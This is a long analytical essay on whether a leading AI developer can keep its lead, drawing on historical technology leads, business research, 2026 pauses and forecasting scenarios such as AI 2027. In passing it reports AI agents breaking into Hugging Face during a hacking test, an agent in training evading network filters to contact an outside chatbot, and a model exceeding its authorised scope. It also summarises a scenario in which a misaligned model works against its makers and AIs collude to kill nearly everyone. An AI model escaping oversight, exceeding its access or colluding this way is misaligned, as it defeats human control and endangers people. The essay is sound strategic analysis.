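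Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he could about the power loom. He and a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, had a working version in Massachusetts by 1814. The Lancashire-born mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium from about 1799. Britain dropped its ban on emigration in 1824 and its ban on exporting machines in 1843, partly because machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

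Customs officers could search a ship for machines but not for a mechanic's skills. Brown's failure before Slater arrived suggests that machines were of limited use without someone who understood them, so the ban on emigration may have mattered more than the ban on exports. Both laws probably delayed followers, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how fast the machines would have spread if Britain had sold them freely.

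Sytsma cites Britain's lead in textile machinery as one that faded despite active efforts to protect it. Britain's dominance of the cotton trade lasted much longer. On the eve of the First World War, more than a century after Samuel Slater took British machine designs to the United States, Britain was still by far the largest exporter of cotton cloth. A leader can lose its monopoly on a method and keep much of the business, because it still has the ports, merchants, trained workers and customers that grew up around the trade.

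### Leads that have lasted

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest features on chips. Japanese researchers demonstrated the idea of printing with EUV light in the 1980s, and American national laboratories did much of the early development in the 1990s with money from Intel and other chip companies. ASML joined that work, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market. Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's EUV machines in 2019, after about two decades of work.

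Each machine depends on parts that ASML could not easily make. A laser from the German company Trumpf hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and Zeiss, also German, makes the extremely smooth mirrors that guide it. A rival with complete drawings of the machine would still have to reproduce these suppliers' skills. In 2012, three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research, which gave them a direct interest in its success.

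Leading-edge chipmaking has become so hard to enter that outsiders have not caught up, but Intel still lost its lead to an established competitor. More than twenty companies could make advanced chips around 2000, and by 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained at or near the front. Intel had led for decades. It planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016, could not make chips with it reliably, and reached volume production only in 2019. By then TSMC, which had kept investing throughout, had overtaken it.

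Jet engines show how a technology can become harder to copy. In 1946, Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union some of Rolls-Royce's newest engines. Soviet engineers copied them, and by 1950 American pilots over Korea were fighting MiG-15s powered by the copies. Manufacturers now grow turbine blades as single crystals of metal, and the blades work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point. For decades, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce, and General Electric with its French partner Safran have supplied nearly all the engines for large Western airliners. China's own airliner, the C919, entered service in 2023 with engines from General Electric and Safran's joint venture, despite many years of Chinese investment in engines.

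In all of these industries, experienced teams spread over many firms hold much of the essential knowledge. The leaders also sell to the whole market and spend the income on the next generation, so by the time a follower can make today's product, the leaders are selling a better one. An AI project that kept its system to itself would give up the kind of sales that have funded the longest modern leads.

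These leads also last because few competitors have thought them worth contesting. Chipmakers buy only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and as long as ASML would sell to anyone, a second supplier had little to gain. Export controls have since given China a strong reason to try. Superintelligence would be worth so much that later projects would probably race to catch up, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima, rather than give up, as Nikon did with EUV. Even determined efforts can fall short, as China's long difficulties with jet engines show.

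### Companies that were first

Business scholars have studied leads across many more cases than historians of technology have. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews research on why being first might benefit a company. A pioneer can move down the learning curve before others, patent its discoveries, and secure scarce resources such as locations and materials, and its customers may find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer cheaply, wait until the technology and the market are clearer, and exploit changes in either. The pioneer may also respond slowly because it has invested heavily in its old approach. The paper does not analyze a sample of its own, and it does not conclude that pioneers or followers generally win.

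In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis used publications from the time each market began to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent and were still the leaders in only 11 percent of categories. Earlier studies had found market shares of around 30 percent for pioneers, but these relied on surveys of companies that still existed, whose managers could describe themselves as pioneers.

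The companies that did best were the early leaders, those with the largest share when the market first grew quickly. They entered on average 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8 percent of them failed. Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for example, came after Chux, a disposable nappy that Johnson & Johnson had sold since the 1930s. Chux was expensive and few people bought it.

This evidence counts against the idea that coming first is enough, but the results depend heavily on the method, since leaving out the failures had made pioneers look three times as successful. An important difference from AI is that the makers of nappies and similar products competed within the law for customers, and none could use its product to design a better one or to shut down a competitor's factory.

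### How much the record can prove

Historians' examples are a biased sample, like the surveys that Golder and Tellis rejected, because people write about famous leads. They rarely write about leads that ended within weeks, or about most of those that lasted in obscure industries. Bostrom's six cases are all contests between two superpowers, each of which would spend almost anything to match the other, so they are a reasonable guide to a race between the United States and China but a poor one to a race between companies.

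No past technology has improved its own research nearly as fast as some people expect AI to. Machine tools came closest, since workshops used them to make better machine tools. Britain led in machine tools in the early nineteenth century, but by the 1850s its government was buying American machines for its arms factory at Enfield. Users in both countries learned from the tools, so Britain was not the only country to benefit from this feedback. Each round of improvement took years, which gave followers time to buy, copy and rethink the tools. An AI that improved itself in weeks might not give them that time. These precedents are therefore a much better guide if AI improves slowly than if it takes off suddenly.

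Conquest is the strongest historical evidence that a lead can become lasting control. Kokotajlo argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. His wider claim that 30 years' progress was enough for world conquest after industrialisation is a guess, but European colonial empires did cover much of the world. He thinks no single country won because several leading countries were always at a similar level and kept each other in check. Leading AI companies would also keep each other in check if they stayed weeks or months apart.

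Some conquerors succeeded with help that had nothing to do with their technology. In Grace's discussion, one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each led a few hundred Spaniards against an empire of millions. Others answered that the Spaniards also had local rebels on their side, held rulers hostage, and were immune to the diseases they spread. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also gain allies by advising one side in a war between human factions. If so, a leader may not need an overwhelming technical advantage, but its success would depend on divisions among its opponents, which it cannot count on.

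Past technology leads suggest that a lead is hard to keep. Determined rivals matched every technology in Bostrom's table within five years, and neither British law nor American secrecy prevented copying for long. These cases may not show that the first superintelligence would lose its lead, however, because almost none of the leaders went beyond keeping secrets and tried to stop their rivals. Groves was an exception, since he tried to corner the supply of uranium. American forces removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that was to become the Soviet zone, which left the Soviets short of uranium but not without it.

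The Allies went furthest against Germany's nuclear programme, capturing or destroying what they could reach. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water, and Ord says it is unclear whether enough ever reached Germany for a workable plutonium programme. But they did this during a world war, against a country that had already decided in 1942 not to build a bomb.

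## Whether legal and ethical limits handicap an aligned leader

An aligned leader might be even less willing than past leaders to act against its rivals, because its makers may want their AI to obey the law, wait for their approval and leave other countries alone. A rival without those limits would have more ways to get ahead.

### What restraint costs

Restraint could slow the leader in several ways:

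- It puts staff and compute into safety that a rival would put into making its AI more capable.
- It waits while people check what the AI proposes to do.
- It publishes information, or shows it to outside reviewers, that may also help rivals.
- It refuses to deceive, steal, coerce or strike first.

Some legal and ethical limits handicap a leader much less than others. A project that already has the best AI gains little by stealing a worse one. Refusing to sabotage a rival's laboratory could be a much greater handicap, because sabotage might end the race.

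Safety work can also protect a lead. Better security makes a model harder to steal, and a company can't make full use of a system it can't control. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A less careful company might have released such a model and gained a few months, or it might have lost control of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

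### How long a slowed leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of a follower that advances just as fast. If restraint then costs the leader a fraction f of its speed, it loses f months of its lead every month, and the lead is gone after

L / f months

A four-month lead lasts 20 months if legal and ethical limits slow the leader by 20 percent, and 80 months if they slow it by 5 percent. A single delay shortens the lead only by the length of the delay, so a leader that was four months ahead and stopped for six weeks would still be about two and a half months ahead.

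A fixed waiting period sets a leader back further as AI development speeds up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how long a four-month lead would last if the leader made no progress during each wait and its rivals did not wait.

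| Time to build each new model | Speed lost with a 14-day wait | Lead lasts | Speed lost with a 90-day wait | Lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 55 months | 33% | 12 months |
| 2 months | 19% | 21 months | 60% | 7 months |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 8 months | 87% | 5 months |

A two-week wait before using a new model would set a company back by less than two weeks, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But a company that barely notices such a wait today might find it a serious setback once AI could build a successor in two weeks. That is also when people would most need time to check what the AI had built.

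If every project had to wait, none would lose ground to the others. A national law could make competing domestic companies wait, but it would not bind a foreign rival.

### Copying an unconstrained rival

Christiano has suggested a reason why an aligned actor need not fall behind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he considered the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one. The name comes from game theory, where in some games the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could copy it.

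Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans formed 99 equal groups that each copied the AI's methods, each group would gain as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99 percent. Similarly, a leader with three times a follower's resources should be able to keep three times the follower's influence. This suggests that a leader could hold its share, but gives no reason to expect that share to grow.

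Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail, and thought the most important was that alignment might be hard. If so, building a very capable AI would help only people who were content with whatever goals the AI ended up with. An aligned leader has solved alignment once, but it must do so again for each new system, while a careless rival can skip that work.

Several of Christiano's other exceptions come from human weaknesses. People need food, air and a habitable planet, so an AI that needed none of these could threaten them with a plague. An aligned AI takes its aims from people, and a rival might manipulate those people instead of attacking the AI. An AI that didn't mind human extinction might also take risks that people would refuse. People also want to live well now, and may spend resources that an unaligned AI would invest. Christiano thought this last difference might give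 the unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano, saw a deeper conflict between human control and competitiveness. An AI that respected people's mistaken wishes would do worse than one free to ignore them, and people might not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that people could tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure that they remained in control of it, without telling it which kind of company to start. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier work had described much narrower instructions, and they did not settle the matter. Broad instructions would reduce the time the leader spent waiting for approval, but its makers would have to trust the AI's judgement about what kept them in control.

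The assumption also leaves out legal and ethical limits on strategy. An aligned leader can often find a lawful substitute for what a rival does, such as paying for data that the rival would steal, but there is no lawful substitute for a surprise attack. The leader might therefore match a rival's growth but not its aggression, in which case it would need defences good enough to make attacks fail.

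### Legitimacy as an asset

Restraint can also help a company recruit. In his November essay, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Rivals that adopt it take on the same burden, so the company that started it loses less ground.

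Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some recruits name a practice just to seem a good fit. His more serious objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race. He thinks the safety standards Anthropic encourages others to match are still badly inadequate, and that a company could set an example just as well from second place.

Countries might also join a leader they trusted. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, describes Amodei's earlier proposal for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. That support could matter a great deal if Davidson is right that a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. But allies learn from shared technology, so a leader that gained partners this way might also speed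 up the technology's spread.

A trusted leader might also face less resistance. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rival states would have good reason to spy on the project or attack it before it finished. Rivals would have less reason to do so if they believed the owner would leave them alone.

That belief is hard to earn because rivals can't see a leader's intentions, and the leader may change its promises. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. They add that its new safety reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which gives outsiders better evidence. A government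 that feared for its survival would probably want to inspect the project itself.

### Using a temporary lead to stop rivals

A leader that was losing ground could keep its position by stopping its rivals before they caught up. Bostrom expected human leaders to hesitate because they dislike staking everything on a gamble, can't foresee the results and distrust their fellow conspirators. A commenter on Grace's post noted another barrier, that people follow moral rules as well as weighing costs and benefits. The commenter doubted that the United States would have accepted even odds of world domination or destruction when only it had atomic bombs.

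An aligned superintelligence would weaken most of these reasons, but not its makers' moral rules, because an AI that did what they intended would not override them. Whether the leader stopped its rivals would therefore depend more on its makers' principles than it did for past leaders.

Mateusz doubts that great superiority would be enough for a leader to impose its will at an "acceptable moral cost". The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off visitors with Stone Age technology. Industrial countries could overpower them, but only by doing something most people would find appalling. However, a leader that wanted only to prevent rival superintelligences would just have to find and disable large computing clusters.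 That is a smaller task than governing people, though still very dangerous if a nuclear power owned the clusters.

Another reader in Grace's discussion described this kind of limited leader. Its AI would let society develop normally and intervene only to prevent existential catastrophes, if possible by interfering with a dangerous AI's hardware rather than attacking people. If most countries had agreed to the rules and shared control of enforcement, the leader would look more like a police force than a conqueror.

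Countries will consent more readily if they can change the rules or leave, but an arrangement that they can leave may not last. The leader would have to choose between a ban that it could enforce forever and one that others could still reject.

Katzke and Futerman would prefer that states agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. Suppose, for example, that each of two countries values mutual restraint at 4, winning alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected value is 3p + 1 from holding back and p + 2 from racing. It should hold back whenever p is above one half, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other would hold back could prevent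 the race.

The result changes if winning alone is worth 5. Racing then gives 3p + 2 and holding back gives 3p + 1, so racing is better at any level of trust, as in the more familiar prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that winning is worth less than it seems because it could lead to a war to stop the winner, loss of control of the AI, or a concentration of power within the winning country. A country that was sure it could align its superintelligence would no longer worry about losing control of it, so it might value winning more and be harder to persuade to hold back.

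The other two dangers would remain. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. They also argue that a system able to overpower other great powers would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that the project's speed and secrecy would already have kept the public from influencing it. Alignment would make this worse if it made the AI loyal to its few controllers. Consent from foreign governments would not protect the leader's own citizens, so enforcement would need domestic checks too.

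Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about inspections because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now, when companies sell many of the models they use for their own AI research.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers have started to make these choices on a small scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the company's earlier pledge with one tied to its position in the race. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there are such competitors and all of them have strong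 safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures and to delay until it can.

Anthropic's July 2026 version of the policy explains why the company would not promise to pause alone. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this is a real problem, and note that earlier versions already allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. But they thought a pause would have been a credible warning that could have prompted others to act, and they wanted Anthropic to push harder for regulation.

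The pledge requires a pause mainly when the leader is clearly ahead. The leading closed companies have recently been weeks apart on public tests, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The policy also sets a high threshold for counting a model as highly capable. The model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must reach roughly double its earlier pace, probably because of automated research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That finding would not by itself meet the second test, because the policy also compares progress with the fastest rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The company can still pause in other circumstances, and in April it added a statement saying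 so.

OpenAI paused work on its models because of particular incidents. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said it had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

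Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said policies on dangerous models might need a separate element on the speed of research.

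At the end of November, Anthropic went further. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had allowed the company to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company chose 14, which suggests how much a company will give up when it can't be sure its rivals will follow.

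The effect on the companies' relative positions is hard to measure. The leading closed companies have recently held the top score on Epoch AI's index for about six weeks at a time, so Anthropic's six-week delay could make it lose a place. But OpenAI also slowed down that autumn, which partly offsets Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect it to fall behind.

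Followers may have gained a little. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, had the shortest launch-day lag that Raschka measured. A slowdown at the frontier could explain this, but so could one unusually good model. A pause in releases can also shorten the measured lag without changing the leader's actual lead. Such a pause may cost a leader revenue without shortening its lead much, whereas a pause in training shortens the lead directly.

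## How AI scenarios model the leader's margin

Whether a leader can delay without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. A few forecasters have written detailed scenarios of the next several years that include a figure for this margin and describe how the leader uses it.

### From six months to two

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. At the end of 2025, its competitors are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is six months behind in mid-2026 because it has fewer and older chips. China's government then starts bringing the country's AI companies into one project.

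Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait for a better model, Agent-2, and steal it in February 2027, in under two hours and with an insider's help. Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails. Its spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them.

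The table shows how the lag changes from that point. A tenfold research speed-up means that one month produces the algorithmic progress that people alone would have made in ten. The speed-up doesn't include progress from adding chips.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | Share of world compute (OpenBrain, China) | Research speed-up (OpenBrain, DeepCent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 16%, 12% | 1.5×, – |
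| August 2027 | 2 months | 20%, 10% | 25×, 10× |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain races on | 3 months | – | – |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | None | 50%, 10% | – |
| February 2028, if OpenBrain slows down | Slightly behind | 50%, 10% | 200×, 150× |

OpenBrain's share for 2026 is its part of the power that AI uses worldwide, 6 of 38 gigawatts.

The scenario's figures for the theft are roughly consistent. By August 2027, DeepCent is progressing about half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has half the compute. If DeepCent drew level through the theft in February and then moved at half OpenBrain's speed, it would be three months behind by August. The scenario's gap is two months, which could be because DeepCent also has a spy who passes on the design of OpenBrain's next model. The theft seems to put DeepCent ahead of OpenBrain's American competitors, whose July releases only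 approach what OpenBrain had in January.

OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two, but the capability gap grows. In 2026, six months of its research produces about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Between June and August 2027, its research speeds up from 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate, so two months of research produces between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

### Which numbers come from a model

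Some of the scenarios' numbers come from separate forecasts. *AI 2027*'s compute supplement projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's chip supply accounts for about a tenfold increase, and much of the rest comes from the leading companies taking a larger share. The supplement also projects that China will keep about 12 percent of the world's compute but combine it in a single national project.

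*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) applies RAND's security levels separately to model weights and algorithmic secrets. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3, enough to stop criminal groups, in 2026, but it isn't protected against leading states until December 2027, ten months after the theft.

The forecasters expected an AI that outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. To time the steps from the first to the second, they estimated how long human researchers would need for each step, then shortened that estimate according to how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need four years and AI made research ten times as fast, the step would take about five months.

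AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years. A two-month lag would be almost as long as the whole ten-week transition but only a thirtieth of the five-year one. By Bostrom's reasoning, only the fast case favours a single winner, so a two-month lag could leave one winner or several.

Very fast research also reaches its limits sooner. In one of the scenario's examples, AI that speeds up research a hundredfold would reach in 18 to 37 days the limits that people would reach in five to ten years. A follower two months behind would then catch up unless the leader found a new approach. OpenBrain starts designing one in September 2027.

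The lag between companies is an assumption. Kokotajlo and his co-writers say they "imagine" the others three to nine months behind. They also chose when the theft happens and that it succeeds. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed these choices, which are still guesses rather than results.

### Spending the lead or keeping it

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in autumn 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Their rival DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using the model. The vote is six to four in favor in one ending and six to four against in the other.

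In the race ending, the committee decides to continue. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. But their AI really is misaligned, and its successor pursues its own goals. Both countries build huge robot armies, and in 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

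A three-month lead therefore never turns into dominance, even with an AI far above human level. *AI 2027 Response*, a critical essay, calls the deal between the two AIs implausible because one is so much more powerful than the other. The objection has some merit, since the scenario's speed-ups imply a large capability gap. In the scenario, though, the leading AI cares more about reliability than speed and would rather share than risk a fight. Bostrom, however, expected a superintelligence to be more willing to gamble than a human government, so the outcome depends on a guess about the AI's preferences.

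In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee shuts down Agent-4. Its replacement is easier to understand but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, the United States and China have equally good AI, so the United States has used up its two-month lead on about two months of safety work.

OpenBrain regains its lead when the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the five trailing American companies' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as China. The scenario assumes that this advantage is decisive because AI now does all the research on both sides, so human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with clever ideas, as DeepSeek's researchers and others sometimes had.

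Even so, the fivefold advantage in compute makes the leader's research speed-up only a third higher than DeepCent's two months later. In August, a twofold advantage and a two-month lead had come with a speed-up 2.5 times as high as DeepCent's. In the scenario, research speed therefore seems to depend more on the quality of each side's AI than on its compute, at least over a few months. American cyberattacks also slow China by 40 percent.

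In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the United States builds an aligned superintelligence in April 2028. In July, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that gives the American side most of the resources in space. Both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI that enforces the treaty. In 2030, a bloodless coup with AI support replaces the Chinese government. Of the scenario's two endings, only this one has an aligned leader, and that leader wins. But its original two-month lead had run out before it built superintelligence, and it won with compute taken over from other companies.

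After their first attempt ended in disaster, Kokotajlo and his co-writers designed this branch to end with humans in control. It shows one way that could happen, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

### Two years or two months

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner treated the margin mostly as a question of security. He expected better algorithms to give the United States a comfortable lead, but thought China could wipe it out by stealing them. With a two-year lead, he thought, the leader could spend some of that time on safety and offer its rivals a deal once they saw that they couldn't win, but with only two months it would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping.

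He didn't calculate either number. They are the ends of a range, and his argument requires only that better security would move the United States towards the longer lead. His view that two months leaves no time for safety work also conflicts with the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain spends exactly two months of its lead on that work and recovers, but only because the government can give it more compute.

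Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, with the United States leading China by 12 to 24 months in one and by only a few months in the other. In the first, the US government closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training on American models. American laboratories make a major advance in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open, and China may gain more from slightly worse AI because it adopts the technology faster. In both, Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no decisive moment, in which a lead attracts allies and talent that lengthen it.

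The paper gives no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months, but a lag that long would require Chinese laboratories to progress at between a sixth and two thirds of the leaders' speed. When Anthropic published the paper in May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind on public tests. For the lag to reach 12 months two years later, Chinese laboratories would have to make as much progress in those two years as the leaders made in 16 months. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only four months' worth.

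A slowdown that large is possible, but it would break with recent experience. A sevenfold compute advantage over China has so far given the United States only a short lead, and Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would raise that advantage to about elevenfold.

### A one-month lead and a negotiated one

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since changed its assumptions about the leader's American competitors. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of the year, and gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only one month behind going into 2027.

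AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

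Under such a deal, the margin that matters is the complying countries' lead over a hidden project that cheats. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* explains that a secret data centre with 5 percent of a country's former compute could do research about 5 percent as fast. It would slowly pull ahead if everyone else had switched off their chips, but it couldn't keep up with large, monitored data centres that were still working. A deal that allows some supervised research may therefore be safer against cheating than a complete halt.

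| Scenario | Leader and follower | Lag in months | What sets the lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | OpenBrain, DeepCent | 2, then 3 | Theft shortens it, compute lengthens it | Misaligned AIs share power and kill nearly everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | OpenBrain, DeepCent | 2, then 0, then a small American lead | Safety work uses it up, merged compute rebuilds it | Treaty that favours the United States |
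| Aschenbrenner | United States and allies, China | 24 or 2 | Security of American laboratories | Deal from strength, or a reckless race |
| Anthropic, loopholes closed | United States, China | 12 to 24, growing | Chip controls and limits on distillation | Democracies set the rules |
| Anthropic, loopholes open | United States, China | A few | Smuggling, foreign data centres, distillation | Close contest |
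| AI Futures Project, 2026 variant | OpenBrain, two American rivals | 1 | Race as it looked in early 2026 | AIs compete for control |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | United States, China | A deal restrains both | Verification | Superintelligence in 2040 |

### How the forecasts have fared

The dates in *AI 2027* now look too early. When it came out, its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they made their median date for an AI that outdoes the best programmers a year and a half later. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, compared with the end of 2027 in *AI 2027*.

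Data on the length of tasks that AI can complete also suggest a delay. The scenario's forecast has AI completing software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 percent reliability, by March 2027. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with 50 percent reliability. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would complete year-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in the second half of 2028. The date could be earlier because 16 hours is a lower bound, but 80 percent reliability would take longer.

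Several of the scenario's forecasts for 2026 were more accurate. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents early that year, although Scott Alexander, who wrote *Introducing Plan A*, also helped write the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. By January 2027, its new model, Agent-2, can triple the pace, while the latest version of the previous model could double it. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the scenario's figure for the previous model, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. According to the *Financial Times*, the companies' security was at or just below SL3 in December, about where the scenario put it.

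The scenario was roughly right about compute as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecast capacity in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, a constant growth rate would give OpenAI nearly 5 in 2026, compared with 6 for OpenBrain in the scenario. The scenario may have overestimated China's share of the world's AI compute, which it put at 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of where chips end up gives China about 10 percent.

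DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 is also plausible, since it falls between the lags of open-weight models on public and private tests. The lag has shortened since 2024, when Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese company had needed over a year to match GPT-4. He warned that theft would shrink the lead, but no public evidence shows that China has stolen a leading model's weights.

AI 2027's least accurate prediction was the size of OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors. It put the gap at three to nine months, but the leading companies have taken the top score from each other every few weeks. A company with a one-month lead over two others has much less time to use it than a company with a six-month lead.

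### Players left out

A scenario can show whether a set of assumptions fits together, as the arithmetic of the theft does, but not how likely those assumptions are. Sytsma's simulations at least covered many combinations of assumptions, whereas a story follows one path, and readers may remember its plot better than its uncertainty. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, partly avoids this problem by having ten endings. But whether one actor dominates or several compete is one of the two variables that define its scenarios, so it is an assumption, and the endings aren't evidence for either outcome.

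Most of these scenarios have two main players. *AI 2027 Response* objects that companies such as Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta would probably still matter, and that their political influence would make nationalisation harder. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leaders of the trailing companies accept token payments for their compute and don't sue. If they refused, OpenBrain would not get the compute that restores its lead.

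Rediscovery also plays little part in the stories. OpenBrain's two breakthroughs of March 2027 rest on published ideas. One lets a model pass its internal calculations back to itself without turning them into words, which researchers at Meta described in a 2024 paper. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it much more computation, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Other laboratories could read the same papers and try the same ideas once they had enough compute, but in the story DeepCent learns about the new model from a spy.

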